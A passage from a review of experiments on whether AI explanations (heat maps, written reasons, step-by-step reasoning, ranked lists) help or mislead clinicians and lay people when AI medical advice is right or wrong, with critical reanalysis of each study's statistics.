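Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested explanations in words. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students, mainly in Britain and Romania, who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays. For every image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right about 70 per cent of the images.

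Every participant read 20 images in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a heat map, with a sentence or two of text, or with both. The text came from a model trained on real radiology reports, so it sounded like a radiologist's note. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, although all the suggestions came from the same one.

Unlike Jacobs and Jabbour, Kayser and colleagues used a working model's own mistakes and the explanations it produced for them. They also assessed the correctness of each explanation separately from that of the advice, by having three experienced radiologists rate how much accurate clinical information the explanation contained. When the advice was wrong, the radiologists rated how accurately the explanation pointed to findings that would be relevant to the wrong diagnosis. An explanation could therefore be largely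 correct even when the diagnosis was wrong, as with the shadow, the cough and the white cell count in the opening example.

Over all 80 images, the four conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The comparison between text and no explanation gave a clear result only for wrong suggestions whose text was largely correct. In those cases, participants agreed with the AI about 10 points more often than they did without any explanation.

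This is the most direct evidence from trained clinicians that a plausible explanation can make wrong advice more harmful, but it is not strong. Only about 24 of the 80 images carried wrong advice, and fewer still paired it with a good explanation, so a handful of unusual X-rays could have produced the effect. The researchers report that the result was significant at the usual threshold, but some of their effects were no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

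The results for correct advice strengthen the case that text mainly persuades. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants given text explanations were 6.6 points more accurate than those given a heat map and 5.7 points more accurate than those given both. They followed the AI more often overall (67.3 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions) and seem to have paid less attention to the quality of the text.

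Heat maps had a different effect. Participants did better with a heat map when its quality matched that of the advice, and worse when it did not. Those who correctly rejected wrong advice rated a heat map as more useful when the radiologists had judged it less correct, presumably because colour in an irrelevant part of the image showed them that the advice was wrong. Ratings of text explanations showed no such pattern, perhaps because a model trained on radiologists' reports can write a well-formed sentence about a finding that isn't there.

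When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice, combining text with a heat map gave the highest accuracy, 6.3 points above that with no explanation. The benefit of the combination remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One likely reason is that readers could check the text against the heat map. If the text describes an opacity at the base of the left lung but the heat map highlights the right shoulder, the reader can tell that something is wrong.

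But this benefit covers both right advice with a good explanation and wrong advice with a poor one. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the advice, as when the AI gave good reasons for wrong advice, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, a result just short of statistical significance. A doctor can't tell which kind of case she has. Whether the combination helps overall depends on how often a given system attaches poor explanations to its errors. The researchers chose their 80 images so that explanations of every quality were well represented, and the mix in ordinary use could be better or worse.

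### Boxes or example images

Another experiment, published in 2024, compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. It included 220 American physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right six times and wrong twice. About half saw a box around the part of the image that supported the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's.

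When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes gave the right diagnosis 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for those who saw example images, a difference well beyond chance. When the advice was wrong, physicians who saw boxes were right 23.6 per cent of the time (45 of 191 answers), compared with 26.1 per cent (62 of 238) for those who saw example images. This second difference could be due to chance, as a rough interval runs from 11 percentage points worse with boxes to 6 points better.

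Physicians also settled on the AI's answer more quickly when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that physicians were accepting the advice without checking it, and warned that boxes could increase overreliance. A box may instead be quicker to check than a second X-ray, but faster checking should have led physicians to reject more of the wrong advice, and there is no sign that it did.

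In this experiment, boxes helped physicians use correct advice better than example images did. About three-quarters of the diagnoses made after wrong advice were wrong, but all the advice came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation made wrong advice more harmful.

### Step-by-step reasoning and ranked lists

Language models can give longer explanations, and in one experiment radiologists did better with them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short history and one or two scans. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis for each case. A control group of 24 worked alone, and the other three groups saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in different formats.

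In the standard format, the model gave a short answer when instructed to diagnose the patient. In the step-by-step format, it also set out its reasoning (a "chain of thought"). In the differential diagnosis format, it listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short comment on each.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard answer (0.3 to 14.2). The study's figures on wrong advice don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct the model's errors. The table shows how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis, or the first one on its list.

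| Model's diagnosis and explanation | Standard answer | Step-by-step | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | no such cases | 63.3% |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.6 per cent of the time with the standard answer and 30.4 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. This is weak evidence that the longer explanation neither helped them catch errors nor made errors more persuasive. The model was wrong in only four of the 20 cases in the step-by-step format, so the 30.4 per cent comes from 92 answers. Even if the answers were independent of each other, the true difference could be about 14 points in either direction.

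Step-by-step reasoning helped most clearly when the diagnosis was right, especially if the explanation contained a mistake. In those cases, radiologists accepted 94.0 per cent of the diagnoses, compared with 81.2 per cent for the standard answer. The higher acceptance rate benefits patients, but it also suggests that radiologists did not read the steps as critically as the paper proposes.

Part of the gain in accuracy came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own score from 15 of 20 cases to 16. The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways, with conflicting results. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group still did better than the standard group. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three wrong, accuracy was 94.0 per cent with step-by-step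 reasoning and 89.6 per cent with the standard answer, and the effect of the reasoning was no longer significant. They point out that this second analysis excludes the cases in which the advice mattered most.

The standard answer also averaged 63 words and often included a brief justification, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of short and long reasons than of advice with and without a reason. In the paper's example, the standard answer mentions a mass in the eye and tumours in the liver before concluding that the patient has cancer that has spread.

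Radiologists did worst with wrong advice when it came as a list of five diagnoses. They gave the list's first diagnosis 80.0 per cent of the time when both that diagnosis and the comment on it were wrong. This is surprising, because doctors learn to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list seem complete, so radiologists stop looking beyond it. This can't fully explain the result, because the right diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong.

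The comparison between formats is imperfect because each format led the model to make different mistakes. In the paper's example, a woman has a melanoma of the eye that has spread. The step-by-step answer gets this right, but the list begins with metastatic carcinoma, a different kind of cancer that has spread, and doesn't mention melanoma. A radiologist could easily accept a mistake so close to the truth. If several of the list's errors were like this, radiologists would have followed them more often whatever the format. On the cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong, the list group was the most accurate, at 95.8 per cent.

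### The results side by side

The table sorts the experiments by the explanation's effect when the advice was wrong, compared with the same advice without an explanation or with the closest available alternative.

| Effect on wrong advice | Experiment and explanation | When the advice was wrong | When the advice was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful | Kayser and colleagues: text with largely correct content | About 10 points more agreement with the AI than with no explanation | No clear gain over no explanation |
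| More harmful, but the errors differed | Spitzer and colleagues: list of five | First diagnosis followed 80.0% of the time, against 30.6% | Followed slightly less often |
| Harm not reduced | Jacobs and colleagues: four features | Score 0.036 lower (roughly −0.10 to +0.03) | Score 0.003 higher |
| Harm not reduced | Jacobs and colleagues: prescribing rules | Score 0.029 higher (roughly −0.04 to +0.10) | Score 0.004 lower |
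| Harm not reduced | Jabbour and colleagues: heat maps | Accuracy 2.3 points higher (−2.7 to +7.2) | Accuracy 1.5 points higher |
| Harm not reduced | Spitzer and colleagues: step-by-step reasoning | Followed 30.4% of the time, against 30.6% | Followed more often, mainly when the explanation was flawed |
| Harm reduced, but only compared with text alone | Kayser and colleagues: text with a heat map | Accuracy 7.3 points higher than with text alone | Accuracy 5.7 points lower than with text alone when the explanation was poor |
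| Can't be classified | Nagendran and colleagues: five typical measurements | No known errors | No known right answers |
| Can't be classified | Boxes or example images, 220 physicians | No group without an explanation | No group without an explanation |

None of these experiments clearly shows an explanation reducing the harm of wrong advice compared with the same advice alone. The closest result outside the table comes from *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study in which participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.15 on the study's scale with an explanation and by 0.06 without one. When it was right, their confidence rose more with an explanation. A useful explanation should have both effects, but the estimates were very imprecise, and a less confident doctor may still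 give the wrong answer.

The experiments differ in how much an attentive reader could learn from the explanation. A reader would recognise a heat map over body fat as a sign of a flaw only if they knew that models can pick up such shortcuts, and could check a fluent sentence about a plausible finding only by going back to the X-ray. In Kayser's experiment, the explanations that best helped readers tell right advice from wrong paired a claim with a location. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer.

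The experiments also differ in how much the advice influenced clinicians without an explanation. The antidepressant prescribers largely ignored the AI, so explaining a wrong recommendation could do little to strengthen or weaken its influence. Doctors in intensive care changed their doses a good deal in response to a suggestion alone, which left less room for an explanation to add to its influence. Explanations might have more effect in either direction when clinicians are undecided.

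The source of the errors also matters. Jacobs chose poor drugs and Jabbour built biased models, so the researchers controlled what went wrong. Kayser and Spitzer used errors that working models had made, which are more realistic. But a model tends to go wrong on cases that are hard for doctors too, and its explanations vary along with its answers, which makes Spitzer's comparison of formats difficult to interpret.

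Most of the experiments were too small to detect a moderate effect on wrong advice. Suppose an explanation raises the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow from 30 to 35 per cent, which would matter a lot in a busy hospital. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need about 1,400 decisions on wrong advice with the explanation and 1,400 without it, even if all the decisions were independent. Kayser had about 510 in each condition, Jacobs at most 220 for each explanation and Spitzer 92 for step-by-step reasoning. Researchers usually make the AI right most of the time so that it seems realistic, so they collect fewer observations of how clinicians respond to wrong advice, which matters most for safety.

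## Randomised experiments: does expertise protect against a convincing wrong reason?

A dermatologist should be harder to mislead about a mole than someone with no medical training. She is more likely to know the right answer before seeing any advice, and she may notice when a well-written reason doesn't fit the patient. Researchers can't assign expertise at random, so they run randomised experiments on people with different amounts of training and compare the results. These comparisons can't easily show whether experts are better at resisting bad explanations or just know more to begin with.

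### Lay people judging moles

The main evidence comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. It first appeared as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026.

Each lay participant judged 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its level of confidence. The other groups saw a prediction with a heat map, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images. The table gives the change in accuracy from participants' unaided answers, in percentage points.

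| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The types of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations mainly persuade. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the published version, quotes the lead author giving the same effects for written explanations, rounded to 13 and 21.

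The wrong prediction caused most of the harm. Lay people lost 14.6 points when they saw it without an explanation, and another 6.5 when the written explanation was added. In Xu and colleagues' adjusted analysis, the extra loss from the explanation was 4.8 points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 9.3), so it was probably real but could have been very small.

Written explanations still gave lay people the highest average accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. At those rates, they would lower average accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

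Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a wrong model hurt lay people more than a right one helped them (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). This is partly because lay people got about 70 per cent of the images right on their own, so a wrong model could mislead them on more images than a right model could help with.

Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people were about 12 points more accurate with a written explanation than with a heat map. Kayser and colleagues found a similar pattern in doctors and medical students.

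The written explanations applied the usual warning signs of melanoma to ambiguous or partly visible features more often than they described features that weren't there, which they rarely did. In one case, the AI wrongly classified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma and noted that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, so a lay reader had little reason to doubt the conclusion. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the model may have made its tone more confident.

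### Physicians with few right answers to lose

The physicians, who had been in practice for six years on average, had a much harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they entered up to three possible diagnoses while the software suggested names from a list of 445 skin diseases. They had no medical history and could not examine the patient. The AI was correct about 79 per cent of the time.

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy. The estimated changes ranged from zero to about 2 points, depending on the type of explanation, and none was distinguishable from chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes, and Zewe reports that clinicians "caught AI errors".

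But without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. If they did equally badly on the images the AI got wrong, their accuracy on those images could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, even if they had all copied the AI every time. Lay people with written explanations started at about 70 per cent accuracy and lost 21.1 points, or roughly three in ten of their right answers. The same proportional loss for the physicians would have been only about 3.5 points.

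The experiment was too small to detect a loss of that size reliably. The 153 physicians made about 380 decisions on images the AI got wrong. At an unaided accuracy of 11.5 per cent, they would have got about 44 of these right, or about 11 for each type of explanation. A loss of three in ten would mean only three or four fewer correct answers for each type.

Accuracy also stays the same when a physician exchanges one wrong diagnosis for another. For example, a physician might mistake a photographed Lyme disease rash for ringworm. If the AI outputs "atopic dermatitis", a form of eczema, with a persuasive paragraph, and she changes her answer to match, the AI has misled her, but her score is zero both before and after the advice. To show that physicians caught the AI's errors, the researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted its particular wrong diagnosis. The physicians typed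 their diagnoses before and after the advice, so that count should be possible.

Indirect evidence suggests that the physicians were cautious. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right in about 33 per cent of cases, up 21.5 points, and at least one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60 per cent, up 43.5 points. If wrong advice made no difference, these gains imply that when the AI was right, physicians put the correct diagnosis first about four times in ten and somewhere in their list about seven times in ten. Many of them seem to have added the AI's suggestion below their own.

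That habit would protect a physician whose own first diagnosis was right. In this experiment it was wrong nearly nine times in ten, so physicians lost far more by ranking good advice too low than they could have by following bad advice. In clinical practice, a correct diagnosis ranked second might still lead to the right test, so ranking it there is less harmful than rejecting it outright.

The physicians improved most with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least with a written explanation (17.7 points). Zewe presents this as a finding about clinicians. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better, so the written explanations may have made no difference.

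The stronger evidence that physicians read explanations differently from lay people is about how well their confidence matched their accuracy. With written explanations, physicians who were more confident also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), and this improvement held even when the AI was wrong. In lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong. This matters because a physician who knows she is unsure is more likely to refer the patient, even if she can't name the disease.

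### Deferring to the AI, or not knowing the answer

Xu and colleagues also classified participants as "deferential" if they got images right only when the AI did. The label is meant to identify people who follow the AI regardless, but it also covers anyone who didn't know the answers.

Each physician saw at least two images that the AI got wrong. Without seeing any advice, someone with an 11.5 per cent chance of being right about each image would get two wrong 78 per cent of the time. Most physicians could therefore have received the label through lack of knowledge alone.

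The physicians' task differed from the lay people's, which could make the two groups hard to compare, so the researchers gave the physicians' task to the 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, with an interval from 0.4 to 13.0. The researchers take this as evidence that expertise, and not just the difficulty of the task, explains the physicians' resilience.

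This comparison is much better than the one with lay people, because both groups saw the same kind of images and typed their own diagnoses. But students who knew slightly less than the physicians would miss more of these images on their own. If the students' unaided accuracy were 8 per cent, they would miss both images about 85 per cent of the time, which would account for nearly the whole gap. The researchers adjusted for expertise in skin disease, but this would only partly correct the problem. The students' greater reliance on the AI when it was right is more convincing, although people who know less also have better reason to accept help.

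The label creates a similar problem for another of the study's conclusions, that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. Before seeing any advice, deferential lay people scored 65.8 per cent and the others scored 72.5 per cent, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. To avoid being labelled deferential, a participant had to answer correctly on at least one of the two images the AI got wrong, and people who did so had often given the same right answer before the advice. With 12 images, one right answer is worth 8.3 points, so that answer alone could account for the entire gap.

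The physicians may also have been resilient because they made their own diagnosis first. Columbia DBMI reports that they deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming a view.

### Medical students choosing drugs

An experiment with 257 medical students in Wuhan shows the effect of a written reason more clearly, because the students started with more right answers that they could abandon. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked each student to choose the best drug in 15 exam cases with five options. The students divided 100 percentage points among the options, saw advice from GPT-4o, then divided the points again. They earned more money the closer their percentages came to the truth.

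GPT-4o answered 73.4 per cent of the question bank correctly. Half of the students saw only its recommendation, and the other half also saw a paragraph of clinical reasoning. One case was a 68-year-old man who had previously had a heart attack and had very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. The explanation read like a good exam answer. It compared his blood results with their targets, placed him in a very high-risk group and gave reasons for choosing a statin ahead of a drug that mainly lowers triglycerides.

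Accuracy in this experiment means the average percentage that students gave to the right drug. The explanation raised accuracy from 87.4 to 93.7 per cent when the AI was right, and lowered it from 14.3 to 9.4 per cent when the AI was wrong. Khanna and colleagues call this the AI Transparency Paradox.

Different figures for the same experiment are also in circulation. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft, give a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right, a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong, and a net gain of 3.2. These numbers don't fit together. With an AI that is right 73.4 per cent of the time, the net gain would be about 1.9 points:

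0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9

The draft's own results table has the same gain of 6.3 and loss of 4.9 as the later version, which give a net gain of 3.3. The figures 4.3 and 4.6 match two other results from the experiment, the rises in students' implied belief in the AI and in their confidence when the AI was wrong, so the draft's summary may list them by mistake as effects on accuracy.

On average, explanations helped the students. Given a gain of 6.3 when the AI was right and a loss of 4.9 when it was wrong, explanations would lower average accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 44 per cent of the time. The average includes a large loss for students whose first answer was right when the AI was wrong.

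| Student's first answer | AI advice | Accuracy with advice alone | Accuracy with explanation | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

Explanations made students more willing to accept a correction and less willing to keep a right answer, by almost the same amount. The persuasion account predicts this combination. The average effect was positive because the AI had far more chances to correct a student than to mislead one. The results imply that students started out wrong in about 1,100 decisions where the AI was right, and right in only about 330 where it was wrong.

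Even here, the wrong recommendation had a more harmful effect than its explanation. Students whose first answer was right had given it about 80 per cent before they saw the AI's recommendation. The recommendation alone reduced that to 35.7 per cent, and the explanation reduced it by another 14.4 percentage points.

### How accurate the students seemed to think the AI was

Khanna and colleagues also worked backwards from each student's change of mind to the AI accuracy that would have justified it. Suppose a student gives a drug 30 per cent, then 85 per cent once the AI recommends it. By Bayes' theorem, and assuming that a wrong AI is equally likely to choose any of the other four drugs, she has treated the AI as right about 77 per cent of the time. (The paper gives 85 per cent for this example, but its formula gives 77.)

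By this measure, students who saw explanations treated the AI as 88.2 per cent accurate when it was right and 79.2 per cent accurate when it was wrong. Students who saw no explanation treated it as 83.9 and 75.8 per cent accurate respectively, so the explanation added only 4.3 and 3.3 points. The 15.2-point gap between 88.2 per cent and the AI's true accuracy, emphasised in the paper's abstract, was mostly present without explanations.

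The students may not have overestimated the AI by much. Their instructions gave its accuracy as "more than 70 per cent", so a belief of 80 per cent was consistent with what they knew. They could also reasonably expect the AI to do better than its average on questions they recognised as easy. The measure is more useful for comparing students with and without explanations than for deciding how much trust was too much.

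Khanna and colleagues attribute the paradox to explanations that are equally persuasive whether the AI is right or wrong. However, they assume this in their model and report no ratings of the explanations to test it. They contrast this assumption with an experiment by Graeber and colleagues in which people explained answers to one another. Correct answers spread more readily in that experiment, partly because people gave richer explanations for them.

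Some students saw two options with probabilities, such as 70 per cent for one drug and 30 for another, instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, the explanation lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points in the probability format and 3.1 in the single-answer format. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty makes explanations more harmful, but the difference between the two losses could easily be due to chance. After wrong advice, students who saw probabilities were more accurate than those who saw a single answer, both with an explanation (11.6 against 7.3 per cent) and without one (18.2 against 10.4).

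### Whether the strongest students held out better

The paper calls its participants physicians, but all of them were students in their fourth to sixth year. It uses "humble experts" for those who had above-average accuracy and below-average confidence before the advice. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered this group's accuracy by 12.4 points, the largest loss of any group. This may mean that competence makes people easier to mislead, but the strongest students also had the most accuracy to lose.

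| Students, by accuracy before advice | Wrong advice alone | Wrong advice with explanation | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 9.2% | 6.6% | 28% |
| Second quarter | 11.5% | 6.9% | 40% |
| Third quarter | 13.3% | 8.1% | 39% |
| Strongest quarter | 25.5% | 15.5% | 39% |

Accuracy fell by 10 points in the strongest quarter of students and by 2.6 points in the weakest. As a share of baseline accuracy, the loss was almost identical in each of the three strongest quarters. The estimates are imprecise, and the difference between stronger and weaker students was not statistically significant. The results show no sign that knowing more helped students resist a persuasive wrong reason, although the strongest students were still the most accurate after reading one.

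The melanoma study supports the same conclusion, since the best clinicians were no better than the rest at keeping their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only to less competent users, but this would raise average accuracy by about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 they estimate from showing explanations to everyone. Their estimate of 4.7 points for the proposal covers only the weaker half of students and leaves out the stronger half, who would see no explanations and so gain nothing from them. They make the same mistake in estimating the benefit of explaining only the AI's most confident recommendations, which make up 52 per cent of cases. Withholding explanations from the strongest quarter alone would make little difference. The paper reports that explanations lowered this group's accuracy by 2.0 points overall, but its own figures (a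 gain of 4.2 when the AI was right and a loss of 10.0 when it was wrong) give a net gain of about 0.4.

### What expertise protects against

In an earlier experiment, Gaube and colleagues (2023) compared doctors who were experts at a task with doctors who were not. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), explanations helped the less experienced clinicians most and gave the experienced ones no significant benefit. The advice was always correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether experts are better at resisting a bad explanation. The 2025 paper also cites a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues as evidence that clinicians may rely on AI advice even when they say they are sceptical of it, so a doctor's belief that she would catch an error is weak evidence that she would.

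Explanations don't always mislead lay readers either. In one 2025 study, they prompted readers to monitor their own thinking, and helped even when the AI was wrong. This conflicts with the mole experiment and suggests that an explanation's effect depends partly on whether it prompts such self-monitoring.

The clearest benefit of expertise is that experts start with more right answers. A doctor who has already correctly diagnosed heart failure can't make a false confirmation error, and she needs the AI less. Experts may also be slower to adopt advice, as the primary care physicians seem to have been, which would lead them to keep more of their initial answers, whether right or wrong.

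There is little evidence that expertise helps people keep a right answer after reading a plausible argument against it. The physicians in the dermatology study gave too few right answers to test this. The hospital clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues started with many more right answers, and a biased model made them less accurate with or without a heat map. A fairer test would use cases that physicians and students get right equally often on their own, then compare how many right answers each group abandons when given wrong advice with and without a reason.

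## Watching clinicians work: eye tracking, simulation and use in hospitals

Most experiments on AI advice compare clinicians' answers, which can't show whether anyone read the explanation before accepting or rejecting the advice. Eye tracking helps because it records where and how often clinicians look, though not how they interpret what they see. Simulated wards and records from working clinics help show whether results from written cases hold in practice.

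### Dangerous doses on a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward at Imperial College London, with a mannequin for a patient, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, choosing hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses, and the doctor could keep or change her own. Finally, the researchers asked whether she would stop a machine from giving the AI's doses automatically.

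The screen showed four explanations at once: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how it would change the patient's risk of death, which five measurements had counted most, and which three past cases had most influenced the model. The researchers had invented the six recommendations. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure.

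Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion, and the 29 per cent doesn't. Doctors wanted a senior opinion in 40 per cent of cases before they saw any advice and in 57 per cent after unsafe advice, so some of those requests had nothing to do with the AI.

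About one unsafe recommendation in six would therefore have gone ahead unless a senior doctor had caught it. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated how often doctors would stop unsafe advice, because the doses were so extreme. Doctors did much worse in a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. A wrong mammogram category is probably harder to recognise than a wildly wrong dose. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the suggestions did not come from a real tool.

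Doctors who refused the unsafe doses may still have been influenced by them. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The shift did not differ significantly between unsafe and safe advice when measured as a share of the gap between the doctor's first dose and the AI's. Fluid doses shifted by 40 millilitres an hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. The shift after safe advice is close to the 85 to 90 millilitres that Nagendran and colleagues found with written cases in 2023, although they measured it by comparing different doctors' doses for the same patients.

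Each doctor had two unsafe cases. In one of them, the nurse also argued for accepting the AI's doses, following a script and trying up to three times. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and let the unsafe doses go ahead.

### Where the doctors looked

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed usable eye-tracking data from 19 doctors in this experiment. It counted fixations, which are moments when the eye rests on one spot. Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance.

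Doctors did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient significantly more often after unsafe advice either. How much they looked was also not clearly linked to how far they moved towards the AI's dose. The eye tracking therefore provides no evidence that doctors rejected unsafe advice because they had inspected its explanation. They had just chosen a dose themselves, and comparing it with the AI's may have been enough for them to reject the advice.

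However, the study can't rule out that doctors looked more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Fixations on them rose by 25 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the whole screen, and Nagendran and colleagues say they had too few participants to detect a difference.

A more serious problem is that the explanations for each patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so doctors could not have told safe advice from unsafe by studying them more closely. The result therefore doesn't show that doctors would ignore an explanation that exposed an error. The study also can't show whether explanations made unsafe advice easier or harder to reject, because every doctor saw them.

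People usually blink less when they concentrate. Doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's advice and explanations, and 12 times while looking at the chart, monitor and patient. They may have been reading the AI screen less attentively, although a paper chart full of numbers may demand more concentration. Doctors' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not correlate with how much they had looked at it, so asking them is a poor way to find out whether they use explanations.

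### Dermatologists looked less when they agreed with the AI

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of dermatologists as they distinguished melanomas from moles. Each of the 76 participants diagnosed the same 16 images twice, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. The explanation named a feature of the lesion and marked where it was.

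Dermatologists' accuracy rose from 79.9 per cent with the diagnosis alone to 82.7 per cent with the explanation, a statistically significant gain. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The 2024 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues had found a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. The newer system was more accurate and showed only the explanation it was most confident in, which may have helped. But as in the earlier study, the dermatologists saw the explanations last, so repetition may account for some of the gain.

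The gain in accuracy doesn't seem to come only from dermatologists agreeing with the AI more often. In the 753 decisions with eye-tracking data, they agreed with it 644 times without explanations and 658 times with them, a rise of 1.9 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points across all participants. When there are only two possible diagnoses, accuracy can rise more than agreement only if people also follow wrong advice less often. This suggests that explanations did not make dermatologists follow wrong advice more often, but the comparison is rough because the accuracy figure includes participants without usable eye-tracking data.

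Dermatologists also looked at the screen less when their diagnosis matched the AI's.

| | Fixations when they agreed with the AI | Fixations when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis alone | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Chanda and colleagues suggest that agreement with the AI reassures dermatologists, who then feel less need to keep examining the lesion. That would let false confirmation go unnoticed. But easy lesions would produce the same pattern, because they need less study and both doctor and AI are likely to get them right. The researchers also did not ask for a diagnosis before showing the advice, so some of the agreement may come from dermatologists who changed their minds after seeing it.

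### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Researchers can count false confirmation errors in real patients only if they know what the clinician thought before seeing the advice, what the AI showed her, and what the right answer was. The most complete field record comes from 16 primary care clinics that Penda Health, a private company, runs in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently but are not physicians. The clinicians could press a button to send their notes to GPT-4o and receive several paragraphs of comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

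For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 of these visits from mid-2024. The reviewers could compare the clinician's notes from before the advice, the AI's reply and the final notes. They judged 115 replies to contain harmful recommendations, 67 of which were fully or partly reflected in the final notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. In 118 visits, clinicians removed or reduced a risk in their own notes after reading the AI's advice.

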